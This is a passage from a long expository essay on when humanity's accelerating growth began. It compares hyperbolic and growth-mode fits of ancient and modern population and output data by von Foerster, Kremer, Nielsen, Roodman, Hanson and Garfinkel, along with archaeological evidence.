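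It is hard to show from any of these arguments that language was necessary rather than just helpful. An experiment can show that talking makes teaching more effective without showing that silent teaching would have failed. The reasoning can also be circular. Researchers who date language by the appearance of complex tools can't then use that date as evidence that language caused the tools to become complex. Roodman's date for language, 40,000 to 50,000 years ago, is at the late end of the range.

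### Population and climate as explanations

If humans had the necessary ability long before 50,000 years ago, something else must explain why complex tools and symbols appeared late in some places and did not always last. One candidate is the number of people in contact with one another. Powell, Shennan and Thomas (2009) extended Henrich's model of copying to many groups linked by migration, and found that skills accumulated more easily when groups were more densely packed or exchanged more people. They estimated from genetic data that Europe at the start of the Upper Palaeolithic, the period of cave painting and finely made blades, had a population density similar to that of sub-Saharan Africa when modern behaviour first appeared there, tens of thousands of years earlier. A single density threshold could therefore explain why modern behaviour appeared later in Europe than in Africa, without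 any difference in ability.

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) rejected this explanation. They argued that the models link population to cultural complexity only under implausible conditions, such as learners identifying and copying the most skilled person. In many small societies, they noted, children learn crafts mainly from their parents. They also argued that the models' predictions conflict with archaeological evidence and studies of recent hunter-gatherers. This criticism weakens population size as a general explanation, but it doesn't show that population never mattered. The genetic estimates of ancient density are too uncertain to settle the issue.

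A further difficulty is that populations can grow very quickly by archaeological standards. Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger (2009), in *Cultural Innovations and Demographic Change*, calculate how quickly a population grows towards the maximum its technology can support. A population that starts at 1% of that maximum and can grow by 1% a year when food is plentiful reaches 99% of it in about 920 years. If an invention then doubles the maximum, the population catches up in about 460 years. So over tens of thousands of years, the rate of invention usually limited population. A shortage of people could explain a long delay only if it also slowed invention. Richerson and his colleagues think it did, because small groups have fewer inventors and lose complex skills more easily.

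Richerson and colleagues attribute the timing to climate. A sediment core from the Atlantic near Spain suggests that rapid temperature swings were larger in the last ice age than in the previous three. They propose that these larger swings gave humans an advantage over lions, wolves and other competitors, because culture can adapt to new conditions faster than genes can. Hunters with better weapons would then have increased in number.

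The same process could explain why complex tools and symbols seem to come and go in Africa after 100,000 years ago. Successful hunters may have killed so much of their prey that the human population collapsed and its new skills were lost. Richerson and colleagues suggest that in western Eurasia, prey could survive in the cold lands to the northeast, which allowed larger human populations to last.

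This account would explain both the timing and the patchiness, but the evidence for it is thin. The authors say that parts of their scenarios rest on controversial evidence "if not rank speculation". Radiocarbon dates were too imprecise to match individual sites to particular warm or cold spells, so the authors couldn't check whether new tools followed changes in climate.

### The gap between modern anatomy and rapid change

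Richerson and colleagues write that people with broadly modern anatomy lived in Africa from about 200,000 years ago, but that toolkits as complex as those of recent hunter-gatherers became established only after about 50,000 years ago. The length of this gap, about 150,000 years, depends on how strictly modern anatomy is defined. They cite the anthropologist Erik Trinkaus's view that early modern humans kept many archaic features and that fully modern skeletons are well documented only in the last 30,000 years. Under that stricter definition, there was no gap.

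If the onset is dated by ability, it probably came before modern humans existed. Neanderthal tools took 9 to 13 steps to make, Scientific American reports, and some were more complex than the tools modern humans were making at about the same time. The simplest explanation is that both species inherited the capacity for cumulative culture from a common ancestor. Dating the onset by output puts it much later, about 100,000 or 50,000 years ago, and the date varies by region. In northwest China, for example, Upper Palaeolithic tools arrived fairly late and then gave way to a much simpler toolkit at the height of the last ice age.

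Output is a poor guide to ability even within our own species. The first people to reach Australia had to cross open sea, yet they made the older kind of stone tools. Ability is also a poor predictor of when output will start to rise quickly. In 2009 Richerson and colleagues observed that archaeologists had not tried to measure rates of cultural change, so the widespread belief that change had accelerated was only an impression. Step counts and dated lists of traits have since provided better evidence, but neither measures total know-how.

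Small populations invent slowly in Kremer's model, so a long delay between ability and rapid change is not necessarily a puzzle. With the constant from Nielsen's example curve, a population of one million would take about 147,000 years to double, and its technology would improve by only 26% in that time. The population figure is just an illustration, but the calculation shows that hyperbolic growth can produce a gap of the right length without a late mutation or a change in climate. It can't produce skills that appear, vanish and return, which require some way of losing knowledge, such as the population collapses that Richerson and colleagues propose.

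## Population and output fitted with a single curve

Stone tools show what skilled individuals could make, but not how much a whole society could do. To measure that, researchers usually count people or add up what they produce. Both quantities have grown faster and faster, and several researchers have tried to describe the whole record with one hyperbola.

Until recently, better technology mostly led to more people, so population can serve as a proxy for technology. Roodman prefers gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world produces in a year, because he considers output a better guide to a society's capacity to innovate. The choice matters mainly for recent times, because in his figures population growth accounts for about 90% of the doublings in output from 10,000 BCE to 1820, but only 43% of those since.

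Neither quantity measures intelligence. The Black Death killed about a third of Europe's people, but the survivors still knew how to farm and build.

### Where the ancient figures come from

Roodman assembled this series from earlier estimates, with money in 1990 dollars.

| Year | Population (millions) | Output per person ($) | World output ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 BCE | 0.125 | 400 | 0.05 |
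| 10,000 BCE | 4 | 400 | 1.6 |
| AD 1 | 168 | 467 | 78 |
| 1000 | 265 | 453 | 120 |
| 1500 | 438 | 625 | 274 |
| 1820 | 1,042 | 712 | 741 |
| 1950 | 2,528 | 2,104 | 5,318 |
| 2019 | 7,620 | 9,663 | 73,640 |

The population figures for dates before 10,000 BCE come from a 1960 paper by the ecologist Edward Deevey. They are little more than assumed densities multiplied by assumed areas. For 300,000 BCE, he multiplied 85 million square kilometres of inhabited land by 0.012 people per square kilometre to get about a million people. Later estimates are not clearly better. A 1984 paper put the population at half a million between 1 million and 500,000 BCE, but Roodman noticed that the paper's area and density figures multiply to 9.65 million.

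For population figures from 10,000 BCE onward, most researchers use a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. Its figures after 200 BCE rest largely on historical sources such as Roman and Chinese censuses, and its earlier figures rest on archaeology and anthropology. McEvedy and Jones half-jokingly admitted that they occasionally "pulled numbers out of the sky."

Published population series rarely differ by more than 30%, but later writers often copied or adjusted earlier figures. The economist Brad De Long (1998), in *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.*, warned that this agreement doesn't make the figures correct. He also found an estimate for 5000 BC about eight times as large as the others.

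Ancient output is even less certain. De Long noticed that between 1820 and the Second World War, an extra $1,165 of income per person went with an extra percentage point of annual population growth. He assumed the same relationship held earlier and used it to estimate ancient incomes from population growth. Roodman objects that the relationship comes from a period when people were escaping subsistence, so it may not apply to the millennia when they weren't. He assumes an income of $400 a year in 10,000 BCE and fills the gaps between later estimates by letting income rise and fall with population. Both methods therefore derive ancient output partly from population estimates.

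De Long also multiplied growth since 1800 by four, because he estimated that about three quarters of spending now goes on kinds of goods that didn't exist in 1800. With this adjustment, world output grew about 2,200-fold between AD 1 and 2000, rather than about 560-fold.

Roodman takes his error margins from a database built for climate research: 100% either way in 10,000 BCE, 75% in AD 1, 25% in 1700 and 1% in 2000. Kremer argues that random errors in population estimates should hide acceleration rather than create it. If an estimate is too low, growth from it to the next one looks too fast, so small populations appear to grow quickly. A shared bias towards a hyperbola would be more serious, but he sees no sign of one in McEvedy and Jones, who seem to have pictured population jumping after each great invention and then levelling off.

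### The formula for 13 November 2026

In 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois published the best-known fit. They argued that crowding slows the growth of most animal populations because the animals compete. People can communicate and join forces against nature, so a larger population might grow faster. They collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and fitted this curve:

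N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

N is the number of people and t is the year. The exponent B is 1/0.99, or about 1.01, so the curve is almost exactly a simple hyperbola. The decimal .87 corresponds to 13 November 2026, a Friday. The margin of error was five and a half years, so the exact day was a joke. TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported that von Foerster didn't believe the population would become infinite. He and his colleagues wanted governments to control population growth.

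The table compares the formula with the population figures that Roodman later compiled.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.095 | 0.168 |
| 1500 | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| 1900 | 1.48 | 1.56 |
| 1960 | 2.79 | 3.04 |
| 1975 | 3.59 | 4.07 |
| 1990 | 5.03 | 5.27 |
| 2000 | 6.88 | 6.08 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 6.87 |
| 2019 | 23.2 | 7.62 |

For 12 November 2026, the formula gives about 60 trillion people. The actual number was about 8.3 billion.

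Writers disagree about when the formula failed because some look at the growth rate and others at total population. According to Roodman, the growth rate peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968. In his figures, it fell below the formula's rate in about 1974, but the population stayed above the curve until about 1993. Journal articles on the formula, listed by the cybernetics researcher Stuart Umpleby, include "Is Doomsday on Target?" from 1975 and "Still Ahead of Schedule" from 1987, when the growth rate had been below the formula's for more than a decade. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, says that population was still ahead in 1994, although the two were almost level in Roodman's figures. The essay *End of the world in 2026?* dates the divergence to around 2000. Even with modern censuses, then, a change in the growth rate took about twenty years to show in the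 total, and a change in the Stone Age could stay hidden for far longer.

The formula failed because people had fewer children. Births per woman fell from about 5 in the early 1950s to 2.5 in the late 2010s. Kremer attributes the slowdown in population growth to rising incomes, not to war, disease or hunger. Alexander (2019), in *1960*, describes this as a break in the feedback loop, because more wealth no longer led to more people who could become researchers. He adds that AI might restore the loop by turning money into researchers directly.

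Changing the singularity date can also make the formula fit the data for a while. *End of the world in 2026?* gets a reasonably good fit by moving the date to about 2100 and raising the power from 0.99 to 1.17.

### Kremer's million years of population

Kremer started at one million BC and tested whether larger populations grew faster, as his model of inventors predicts. He divided the time up to 1990 into 37 periods and compared the growth rate in each with the population at its start. The best-fitting straight line was

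growth rate (% a year) = −0.002 + 0.524 × population (billions)

An extra billion people was therefore associated with about half a percentage point of extra growth. The slope's standard error is only 0.026, and three other population series gave slopes between 0.50 and 0.82. The constant is zero to within the margin of error, as it should be for a simple hyperbola. Kremer expects population growth to slow as people get richer, so he gives no singularity date. If growth had continued along his line from the 1960 population, population would have reached infinity in about 2023.

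The line explains 92% of the variation in growth rates, but much of that comes from recent decades, when growth rates were highest. The figure fell to 62% when Kremer gave more weight to long periods, whose averages are less noisy. But the relationship doesn't depend on the industrial era. With this weighting, population was already a statistically significant predictor in the data up to 4000 BC, and it stayed significant as he added later periods. Acceleration is therefore detectable by 4000 BC, but it may have begun much earlier.

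The constant matters more for dating an onset because it corresponds to the baseline growth rate a in the crossover equation, dx/dt = ax + bx². Kremer's weighted estimate is 0.0004% a year. Taken literally, it implies that hyperbolic growth overtook the baseline when the population was about 750,000, a level Deevey's figures place between 1,000,000 and 300,000 BC. But the standard error is 0.0012 percentage points, three times the estimate, so the data are compatible with no baseline growth at all or with a crossover at about 5 million people, around 5000 BC.

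Kremer's other test compares regions instead of periods. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age separated the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island from one another. If these regions started with similar technology and population density, the largest had the most inventors and should have advanced furthest by 1500, when contact resumed.

| Region | Land (million km²) | People per km² in about 1500 |
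|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018 to 0.074 |

Kremer judges that the four larger regions ranked in the same order by technology as by land area. If area made no difference, the chance of that would be 1 in 24. The last inhabitants of Flinders Island, the smallest of the five, died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut it off. Including Flinders Island reduces the chance to 1 in 120.

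This is valuable evidence because every region had roughly the same amount of time. A worldwide change at a particular date could not explain why their outcomes differed so much. But there are only five cases, and the regions differed in more than size. The Old World, for example, had better animals to domesticate.

Kremer's equation predicts the ranking of the regions better than their population densities. When he adjusts it to match the Old World, it predicts only 0.056 people per square kilometre in the Americas, less than a sixth of the estimated density. The adjustment also requires a slope more than six times as steep as the one from his regression. The regression's slope is too shallow for the world population series as well. At that slope, growth from 4 million people to 170 million would take about 47,000 years, but in the series it took only 10,000. Population grew too fast after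 the ice age for a simple hyperbola to fit both that period and modern times.

### Nielsen's three hyperbolas

Nielsen fits his straight line, 1/S = a − kt, to population and output since AD 1. For population in billions, a is 8.724 and k is 0.004267, which gives a singularity date of 2044. For world output in billions of dollars, a is 0.01716 and k is 0.000008671, which gives 1979. He says both series began to move onto slower paths around 1950. Output had to fall below its fitted curve before 1979, because the curve goes to infinity that year.

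In his earlier study of the past 12,000 years, he needed three hyperbolas to fit population, covering 10,000 to 500 BC, AD 500 to 1200, and 1400 to 1950. The gaps between these periods were transitions, and a third transition has been under way since 1950. Historical events can account for some of this. Between 1200 and 1400, the Mongol conquests reduced China's population from 115 million to 86 million, and the Black Death struck Europe.

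The three stretches cover 89% of the period, but they are hard to reconcile with Nielsen's claim that growth had no breaks and a single mechanism. His argument that a hyperbola has no starting point applies within each stretch, but each has its own a and k, and someone has to choose its boundaries. A fit with six constants and several chosen boundaries is much weaker evidence for a hyperbola than a fit with one straight line. His single line for the years since AD 1 also runs straight through the first two transitions, and it gives 115 million people at AD 1, about a third below the usual estimate.

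Nielsen can fairly reply that he set out to refute the claim that growth took off from stagnation, and that a pause between two periods of hyperbolic growth is not such a take-off.

### Roodman's random histories

Roodman wanted a model in which history could have turned out differently. If an epidemic delays an important invention by centuries, everything that depends on the invention comes later too. An ordinary regression treats the surprise in each period as separate noise. Roodman's equation adds a small random push at every moment, and later growth builds on the result:

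dY = (s × Y^(1 + B) + δ × Y) dt + σ × √(Y × Y^(1 + B)) dW

Y is GWP in billions of dollars. The part in brackets is the hyperbola with baseline growth δ. The rest is the random part, where dW is a tiny step up or down and σ sets the strength of the shocks. Roodman chose the square-root term for convenience, because substituting X = Y^(−B) then turns the equation into one that financial economists know how to solve. The solution gives the probability of every possible GWP at a later date, given GWP now. He could therefore look for the values of s, B, δ and σ that made the actual record most likely, even though the gaps between his data points range from nine years to 5,000.

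One variable is too few to describe a whole economy, but Roodman justifies using one with his larger model of technology, capital, population and skills. When that model explodes, all four variables go to infinity at the same moment, and each comes to follow a one-variable equation of this kind.

Roodman's preferred fit starts in 10,000 BCE with 4 million people producing $400 each, or $1.6 billion in total. The exponent B is 0.55, so a tenfold rise in GWP multiplies the growth rate by about 3.6. The baseline is slightly negative but indistinguishable from zero. The exponent is lower than in Kremer's simple hyperbola, and the resulting curve fits the years after the ice age better. Roodman's fit to population alone has almost the same exponent, 0.56, and in that fit population takes roughly 9,000 years to grow from 4 million to 168 million.

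When the model starts from a gross world product (GWP) of $1.6 billion, the median year of explosion is 1527, with a standard error of more than 3,000 years. In a sample of 20 simulated histories, one exploded by 3000 BCE and others hadn't by AD 5000. When the model starts from GWP in 2019, the median year is 2047, with a standard error of eight years. Under the model, the chance that growth never explodes from this later starting point is about 1 in 10^69.

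Large errors in the ancient figures would change these results only slightly. When Roodman cut the earliest figures by almost two thirds and later ones by less, B fell to 0.49 and the date moved to 2050. Raising them by the same proportions gave a B of 0.62 and a date of 2043.

The recent figures are a bigger problem. His constants imply that output should have grown by about 7% in 2019, but in his own series it grew by 2.9%. They also imply that random shocks would typically move output by about 10% a year, far more than they really do. With data only up to 2000, the median explosion year was 2031. Adding the next 19 years of data delayed it by 16 years, to 2047.

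The estimated explosion date also depends on the proxy. For population, the median explosion year projected from 2019 is 2175, because the fall in birth rates makes an early explosion less likely. For income per person, B is 1.7, and the median simulated history explodes before 6600 BCE. A single hyperbola describes living standards poorly because they rose so suddenly.

### The start date as an input

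The fits begin at very different times, and in each case the researcher chose the date before fitting anything.

| Fit | Starts in | Quantity | B | Singularity date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Von Foerster and colleagues | AD 1 | Population | 1.01 | 2026 |
| Kremer | 1,000,000 BC | Population | 1 (assumed) | None given; about 2023 if extended |
| Nielsen | AD 1 | Population | 1 (assumed) | 2044 |
| Nielsen | AD 1 | Output | 1 (assumed) | 1979 |
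| Roodman | 10,000 BCE | Output | 0.55 | 2047 |
| Roodman | 10,000 BCE | Population | 0.56 | 2175 |

Von Foerster and his colleagues started their fit at the earliest population estimates they had collected. When they ran their formula backwards for fun, it gave about 200,000 people a million years ago and a single person about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. Nothing in the curve marks a beginning. They noted that the formula assumes people communicate with one another, which is meaningless that far back.

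Kremer began his analysis a million years ago because he dated *Homo erectus* to that time. He credited the species with inventing tools, so he expected it to follow his model. Archaeologists have since found much older tools, so the same reasoning would now give an earlier date. He also tried starting with *Homo sapiens* 200,000 years ago.

Roodman starts in 10,000 BCE because older numbers are especially conjectural and because of the change that language brought. Both are good reasons for caution, but the date he gives for language would allow a start tens of thousands of years earlier. His series has only one figure between that date and 10,000 BCE, Deevey's for 25,000 BCE. 10,000 BCE is also where McEvedy and Jones's estimates begin.

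He also fit the longer series. He ran each version both with every year after 1950 and with roughly one year in ten, since booms and recessions in the yearly figures might distort the long-run trend. The last column gives the critical size below which the economy tends to shrink, converted here into people at $400 per person.

| Start | Data after 1950 | B | Chance of ever exploding, from the start | Median explosion year, from the start | Median explosion year, from 2019 | Critical size |
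|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 BCE | Every year | 0.52 | 2% | Never | 2060 | 193,000 |
| 1,000,000 BCE | Every ten years | 0.63 | 39% | Never | 2041 | 112,000 |
| 10,000 BCE | Every year | 0.43 | 85% | 3620 | 2073 | 2.9 million |
| 10,000 BCE | Every ten years | 0.55 | Almost 100% | 1527 | 2047 | 172,000 |

The dates counted from 2019 differ by only 32 years, but the estimates made from the start differ greatly. In the first row, humanity had a 98% chance of never taking off. Roodman suggests two explanations. Our ancestors may have been very lucky, and only a lucky species would be around to fit the curve. Or the model may leave out too much, such as how population growth kept incomes near subsistence, and the change that came with language.

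Of these results, only the critical size could date an onset, as the time when humanity became large enough for growth to sustain itself. If the critical size was 193,000 or 172,000 people, Deevey's figures show that humanity reached it between 1,000,000 and 300,000 BCE. If it was 2.9 million, humanity reached it between 300,000 and 25,000 BCE, and if it was 112,000, humanity had already passed it when the series began. The preferred fit does not help to choose between these dates, because the standard error of its critical size is about six times the estimate.

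## Population and output tested for breaks

If output followed a single hyperbola, the farming and industrial revolutions were parts of one accelerating curve. On the rival view, growth was steady for long periods and sped up only a few times, so each speed-up is a distinct onset that can be dated. Hanson summarized this view in Fox Business' *What the History of Humanity's 3 Great Accelerations Suggests About the Next* (2016), describing three ages of steady growth, with sudden transitions after which the economy doubled at least 50 times as fast.

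### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson fitted 54 estimates of world output since 2 million BC, most of them De Long's. His first model adds four exponentials, each a growth mode with its own doubling time and starting size. The slowest mode dominates at first because it starts much larger, until a faster one overtakes it. Three exponentials fit visibly much worse, because simply adding them makes the change from farming to industry too sharp.

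His second model has only three modes but lets the speed of each transition vary:

output = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

Here x is the older mode, y is the newer one, and a sets how abruptly y takes over. This is a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function. If a = 1, output is the sum of the two modes. If a is very large, output equals whichever mode is larger, so growth switches from one rate to the other at once. If a is between 0 and 1, the modes complement each other and the switch is slow. The best fit has a = 2.4 for farming, which competed with hunting for land and labour. For industry it has a = 0.094, and Hanson suggests that better farming freed workers for industry while industry supplied farms with new technology.

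| Mode | Doubling time, addition | Largest mode from | Doubling time, CES | Largest mode from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2,000,000 BC | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BC |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | – | – |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 |

These figures come from the May 2000 version. Hanson revised the paper several times that year, but the fit seems to have changed very little. A draft he discussed on a mailing list in March 2000 gave 2019 for industry, and a mailing-list summary from September 2001 gives 904 years for farming. His forecast changed more. The May abstract suggests that a future mode could double output in weeks, while a later abstract gives days.

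Hanson's growth-mode models have average errors of 1.8% (the addition model) and 1.7% (the CES model), while the best-fitting hyperbola has an average error of 10% and goes to infinity in 2004. But the comparison is unfair to the hyperbola, which has at most three adjustable constants, while each of Hanson's models has eight. A smooth hyperbola also can't allow for shocks, such as a plague or a lucky invention, that shift everything after them. When Roodman added such shocks, using four constants in all, output since 10,000 BCE stayed mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of his simulated histories.

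Whether growth in Hanson's hunting mode looks steady depends on the early population figures used. Hanson replaced Deevey's three oldest figures with two newer ones, about 10,000 people in 2 million BC and half a million in 750,000 BC. With 4 million people in 10,000 BC, these give nearly constant doubling times of about 220,000 and then 250,000 years. Deevey's figures give about 230,000, then 160,000, then 60,000 years, so they show acceleration long before farming. Roodman distrusts both replacements. The 750,000 BC figure contains the arithmetic error he found. The 2 million BC figure is based on genetic evidence about the breeding population from which people today descend, which could be much smaller than the total population at the time.

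### When the modes began

The two models date industry's dominance 117 years apart partly because "largest mode" means different things in each. The modes add up to world output in the addition model but not in the CES model. With the CES model's a = 0.094, two equal modes of size 1 combine to give about 1,600, so in 2020 either mode alone would have produced only about 1/1,600 of world output. The CES date therefore doesn't mark the year in which industry reached half of any measurable quantity.

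The models differ less on when growth sped up. The last column below shows the date by which the growth rate was twice that of the older mode, calculated by applying the crossover criterion to Hanson's fitted constants. Hanson did not publish these dates.

| Transition | Model | New mode largest | Growth rate twice the old one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting to farming | Addition | 4700 BC | About 11,700 BC |
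| Hunting to farming | CES | 4856 BC | About 7900 BC |
| Farming to industry | Addition | 1730 (unnamed), 1903 (industry) | About 1500 |
| Farming to industry | CES | 2020 | About 1540 |

By this criterion, the industrial acceleration began in the first half of the sixteenth century in both models, long before steam power. The models' dates for the farming transition differ more because that transition is sharper in the CES model.

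Neither fit supports the claim in *Testing My Growth Model* that growth accelerated smoothly from about 100,000 years ago. Growth first reaches 10% above the hunting rate around 14,500 BC in the addition model and around 9100 BC in the CES model.

Hanson also tested how well the models predict using only data up to 1900. The addition model predicted 35-fold growth in output by 2000, and actual growth was 37-fold. The CES model predicted only 22-fold growth because it put the industrial transition in 2060 instead of 2020, though its estimate of industry's doubling time, 6.4 years, was almost exactly right. Hanson concludes that the method estimates growth rates more reliably than dates, which is a serious weakness for anyone using it to find an onset.

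Growth since Hanson wrote provides another test. With his constants, the addition model predicts that output would grow about 2.4-fold between 2000 and 2019, and the CES model predicts about 2.7-fold. In Roodman's figures, output doubled. Hanson's data include De Long's extra allowance for new kinds of goods, and continuing that allowance at its average pace would raise actual growth to about 2.3-fold. The addition model did better in both tests, although Hanson prefers the CES model.

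An exponential also has no beginning, which is a problem for the addition model. Roodman objected in an online discussion that the model, taken literally, implies the seeds of every later revolution were already present 2 million years ago. If farming supported 3 million people in 4700 BC and had always doubled every 860 years, it supported one person in about 23,000 BC and a fraction of a person before that. The model therefore needs a separate explanation of how each mode started. Hanson suggests that a new mode may become possible only once the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology.

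For industry, he looked for something already growing at the new rate while still small, and the best match was science. The number of scientific journals doubled about every 30 years from 1650 to 1750 and about every 15 years after that, while world output in 1750 took about a century to double. This is weak evidence, as he says, because many small things grow quickly for a while. But it suggests knowledge may have begun growing at the modern rate well over a century before output did.

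### Garfinkel's regressions

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel tested whether growth was already accelerating before industrialization. He fitted the equation growth rate = s × P^B, where P is population, to a series starting in 10,000 BC, beginning with the early data and adding later points one at a time. B did not become significantly greater than 0 until about 1750, although it was significantly less than 1.

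Growth may still have been accelerating before then. With data up to 1700, the confidence interval for B ran from roughly −0.2 to 0.5. If B were 0.5, population would have been growing about ten times as fast in 1500 as in 10,000 BC. The data are consistent with that much acceleration, but also with none.

The result also depends on how the periods are weighted. When Garfinkel weighted them by length, B was significantly above 0 for most of the series. But this was mostly due to one data point, 10,000 to 5000 BC, which covers 43% of the time up to 1750. Without it, B again became significant only around the Industrial Revolution. That point roughly covers the arrival of farming, so removing it also removes most of the evidence for a break at that time. Kremer's weighted regression, in which acceleration was already significant by 4000 BC, also relied on a handful of very long periods.

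Garfinkel then pointed out that a positive B need not mean continuous acceleration. He imagined a population that doesn't grow before 1700 and grows by a constant 2% a year afterwards. Its growth accelerates only once, yet the regression gives a positive B. For example, if the population stays flat for five 35-year periods and then doubles in each of the next six, as it would at 2% a year, the best fit has B = 0.35.

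| Period starting | Population | Actual growth (% a year) | Fitted growth | Actual minus fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1525 to 1665 (five periods) | 1 | 0 | 0.73 | −0.73 |
| 1700 | 1 | 2 | 0.73 | +1.27 |
| 1735 | 2 | 2 | 0.93 | +1.07 |
| 1770 | 4 | 2 | 1.18 | +0.82 |
| 1805 | 8 | 2 | 1.51 | +0.49 |
| 1840 | 16 | 2 | 1.93 | +0.07 |
| 1875 | 32 | 2 | 2.46 | −0.46 |

Growth is slow at small sizes and fast at large ones, and the regression can fit this pattern only with a positive B. With ten periods of stagnation instead of five, B rises to 0.47, not far below Roodman's estimate of 0.55 for real output. Projected forward, the fitted curve would go to infinity, although this population has grown at a constant rate since 1700.

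Roodman replied that the artificial example leaves out the error term. Any curve will fit any data if the errors can take any form. A regression assumes that the errors are independent, and Kremer had checked whether his were. In the example they clearly aren't, because the fitted growth is too high five times in a row and then too low five times in a row. A standard check for correlation between successive errors would expose the break.

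The same standard counts against Hanson's fit. He describes its main errors as fluctuations lasting 500 to 1,500 years, so they aren't independent either.

### Roodman's surprise test

In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman ran this kind of check on his own model. He fitted it to output up to 1700 and simulated thousands of paths from there to 1820. Actual output in 1820, $741 billion, was at the 95th percentile of the simulated values. He repeated this for 14 dates from 1600 to 2019, each time using only earlier data.

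One result at the 95th percentile is not remarkable among 14. The stronger evidence is that 1820, 1870 and 1913 were all above the 90th percentile, even though Roodman tested the later two with a model already fitted to the rapid growth up to 1820. If the model were right, the chance of three such results in a row somewhere among the 14 would be about 1%. The four results since 1990 were all at low percentiles. Roodman concluded that growth in the nineteenth century broke with the past.

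In the artificial case, growth is well above the fitted curve just after the break, then gradually falls below it. Real output followed much the same pattern. In a version of the test that used the full series, Roodman found that the percentiles rose from 1820 to 1913 and fell steadily after 1960. A jump to a new, constant growth rate would produce this pattern, because the hyperbola would keep predicting more acceleration. But falling birth rates could also explain the later decline, so the pattern doesn't prove that growth was steady before industrialization.

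The test can't date the break precisely, because the series has no figure between 1700 and 1820. It also can't test for a break at the start of farming, because the model often failed to fit the earliest stretches of data and became stable only when the series reached about 1500.

### How much should simplicity count?

Roodman and Paul Christiano replied to Garfinkel at length. Roodman's main objection was that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether B equals 1, as in Kremer's model, when the important question is whether B exceeds 0, which is enough for a singularity. Garfinkel accepted this. He added that, even with accurate data, he would call growth between 5000 BC and 1700 consistent with the hyperbolic view only if B was not significantly below 0.5. His own estimate up to 1700 is on that borderline.

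Christiano argued that three exponentials need more constants than a hyperbola, so they should fit better even if they are wrong. He also thought they fit very badly after 1500, when the data are best. He believed people take the three-exponential model seriously only because of the popular idea that farming and industry were revolutions. He said Garfinkel should distrust that idea too if he distrusts old population figures because they are guesses.

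Garfinkel answered that a transition between two kinds of economy need not look like a switch from one exponential to another, so a poor fit during the transition provides little evidence. He suspected that growth before industrialization was irregular but subject to a rough upper limit. No simple equation describes that possibility, which makes it hard to test.

They agreed that the evidence for acceleration between the two revolutions is weak. Christiano calculated that if output grew fivefold from AD 1 to 1700, the same rate over the previous 10,000 years would have multiplied it 13,000-fold. It obviously grew far less than that, so growth must have sped up. But he conceded that the argument depends on the population estimate for AD 1. In Roodman's series, raising that estimate by 41%, from 168 million to 237 million, would make average growth from 10,000 BC to AD 1 equal to average growth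 from AD 1 to 1500. That increase is well within the 75% error margin for that date.

For industry, Garfinkel also used evidence beyond world totals. Britain produced far more than its share of the important inventions, while China, with about 30 times as many people, is usually thought to have made very little technological progress in the same period. He argued that this contrast is hard to explain if growth depends mainly on the number of people. The contrast also fits the economic historian Robert Allen's account, in which high wages and cheap coal made labour-saving machines worth inventing in Britain first. Garfinkel listed many other differences between farming and industrial economies, in energy, transport, education, law and research.

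Christiano thought the long list of causes made a sudden break less likely. If many separate causes each raised growth a little at different times, growth would rise smoothly. A break requires them to change together, which would need its own explanation. He found farming a better candidate, because farmed food can increase steadily while foraged food does not, so total growth rises once farming supplies a large share of food. Garfinkel replied that the causes could have triggered one another, though he admitted that historians' accounts of this are never fully satisfying.

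The dates estimated from growth rates, 1500 and 1540, are poor guides to when inventiveness began to increase. Garfinkel attributes much of the population growth in Europe and China after 1500 to wider trade and to crops from the Americas, such as potatoes and maize, which grew on land unsuitable for wheat or rice. Output therefore accelerated partly because of a one-off exchange of plants, without a matching rise in the rate of invention. In the same discussion, the economic historian Anton Howes pointed out that even an astonishing advance in manufacturing in 1300 might barely have affected total output, because most of the economy was farming.

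### Radiocarbon estimates of population

Researchers can use radiocarbon dating to estimate ancient populations without guessing how many people lived on each square kilometre. They count the dated pieces of charcoal, bone and other remains from each period, assuming that more people leave more behind, and then correct for the loss of older remains. This correction can easily change the result, because without it, if 0.02% of remains disappear each year, a constant population will seem to double every 3,500 years.

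In most of the regional graphs that Garfinkel examined, population surged and then levelled off or fell. The archaeologists often linked the surge to the start of intensive farming. Over the few thousand years around each surge, population grew about as fast as the usual estimates for AD 1 to 1500. This favours a break at the start of farming, with no clear acceleration afterwards. Because the surges came at different times in different regions, the world total would have risen more smoothly than the population of any one region.

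Christiano doubted that the remains track population when people are changing how they live. Farmers in a village may leave more charcoal and rubbish than the same number of foragers, so remains could surge even if the population did not. He also suspected that some archaeologists had used the surge itself to date the start of intensive farming. Garfinkel estimated about a one-in-three chance that radiocarbon dates are useless for settling this dispute.

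The graphs also leave the average growth rate uncertain. Christiano thought they allowed for populations that doubled about every 2,000 years between 10,000 BC and AD 1, compared with every 230,000 years in Hanson's hunting mode.

Growth that fast can't have been normal for long before 10,000 BC, since it would turn 10,000 people into 4 million in about 17,000 years. Either growth sped up around the end of the ice age, because of farming, a better climate or both, or foragers had always grown at roughly this rate between collapses. In the second case, Hanson's 230,000 years is an average over booms and crashes, and the onset was when the crashes became rarer or less severe.

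### Which breaks survive

| Possible break | Hanson's modes | Garfinkel's regression | Roodman's surprise test | Radiocarbon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 50,000 years ago | No separate mode | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Start of farming | Yes | Only if long periods count for more | Too little data | Surges in many regions, at different dates |
| Between farming and 1500 | None | None detected | Too little data | Local rises and falls |
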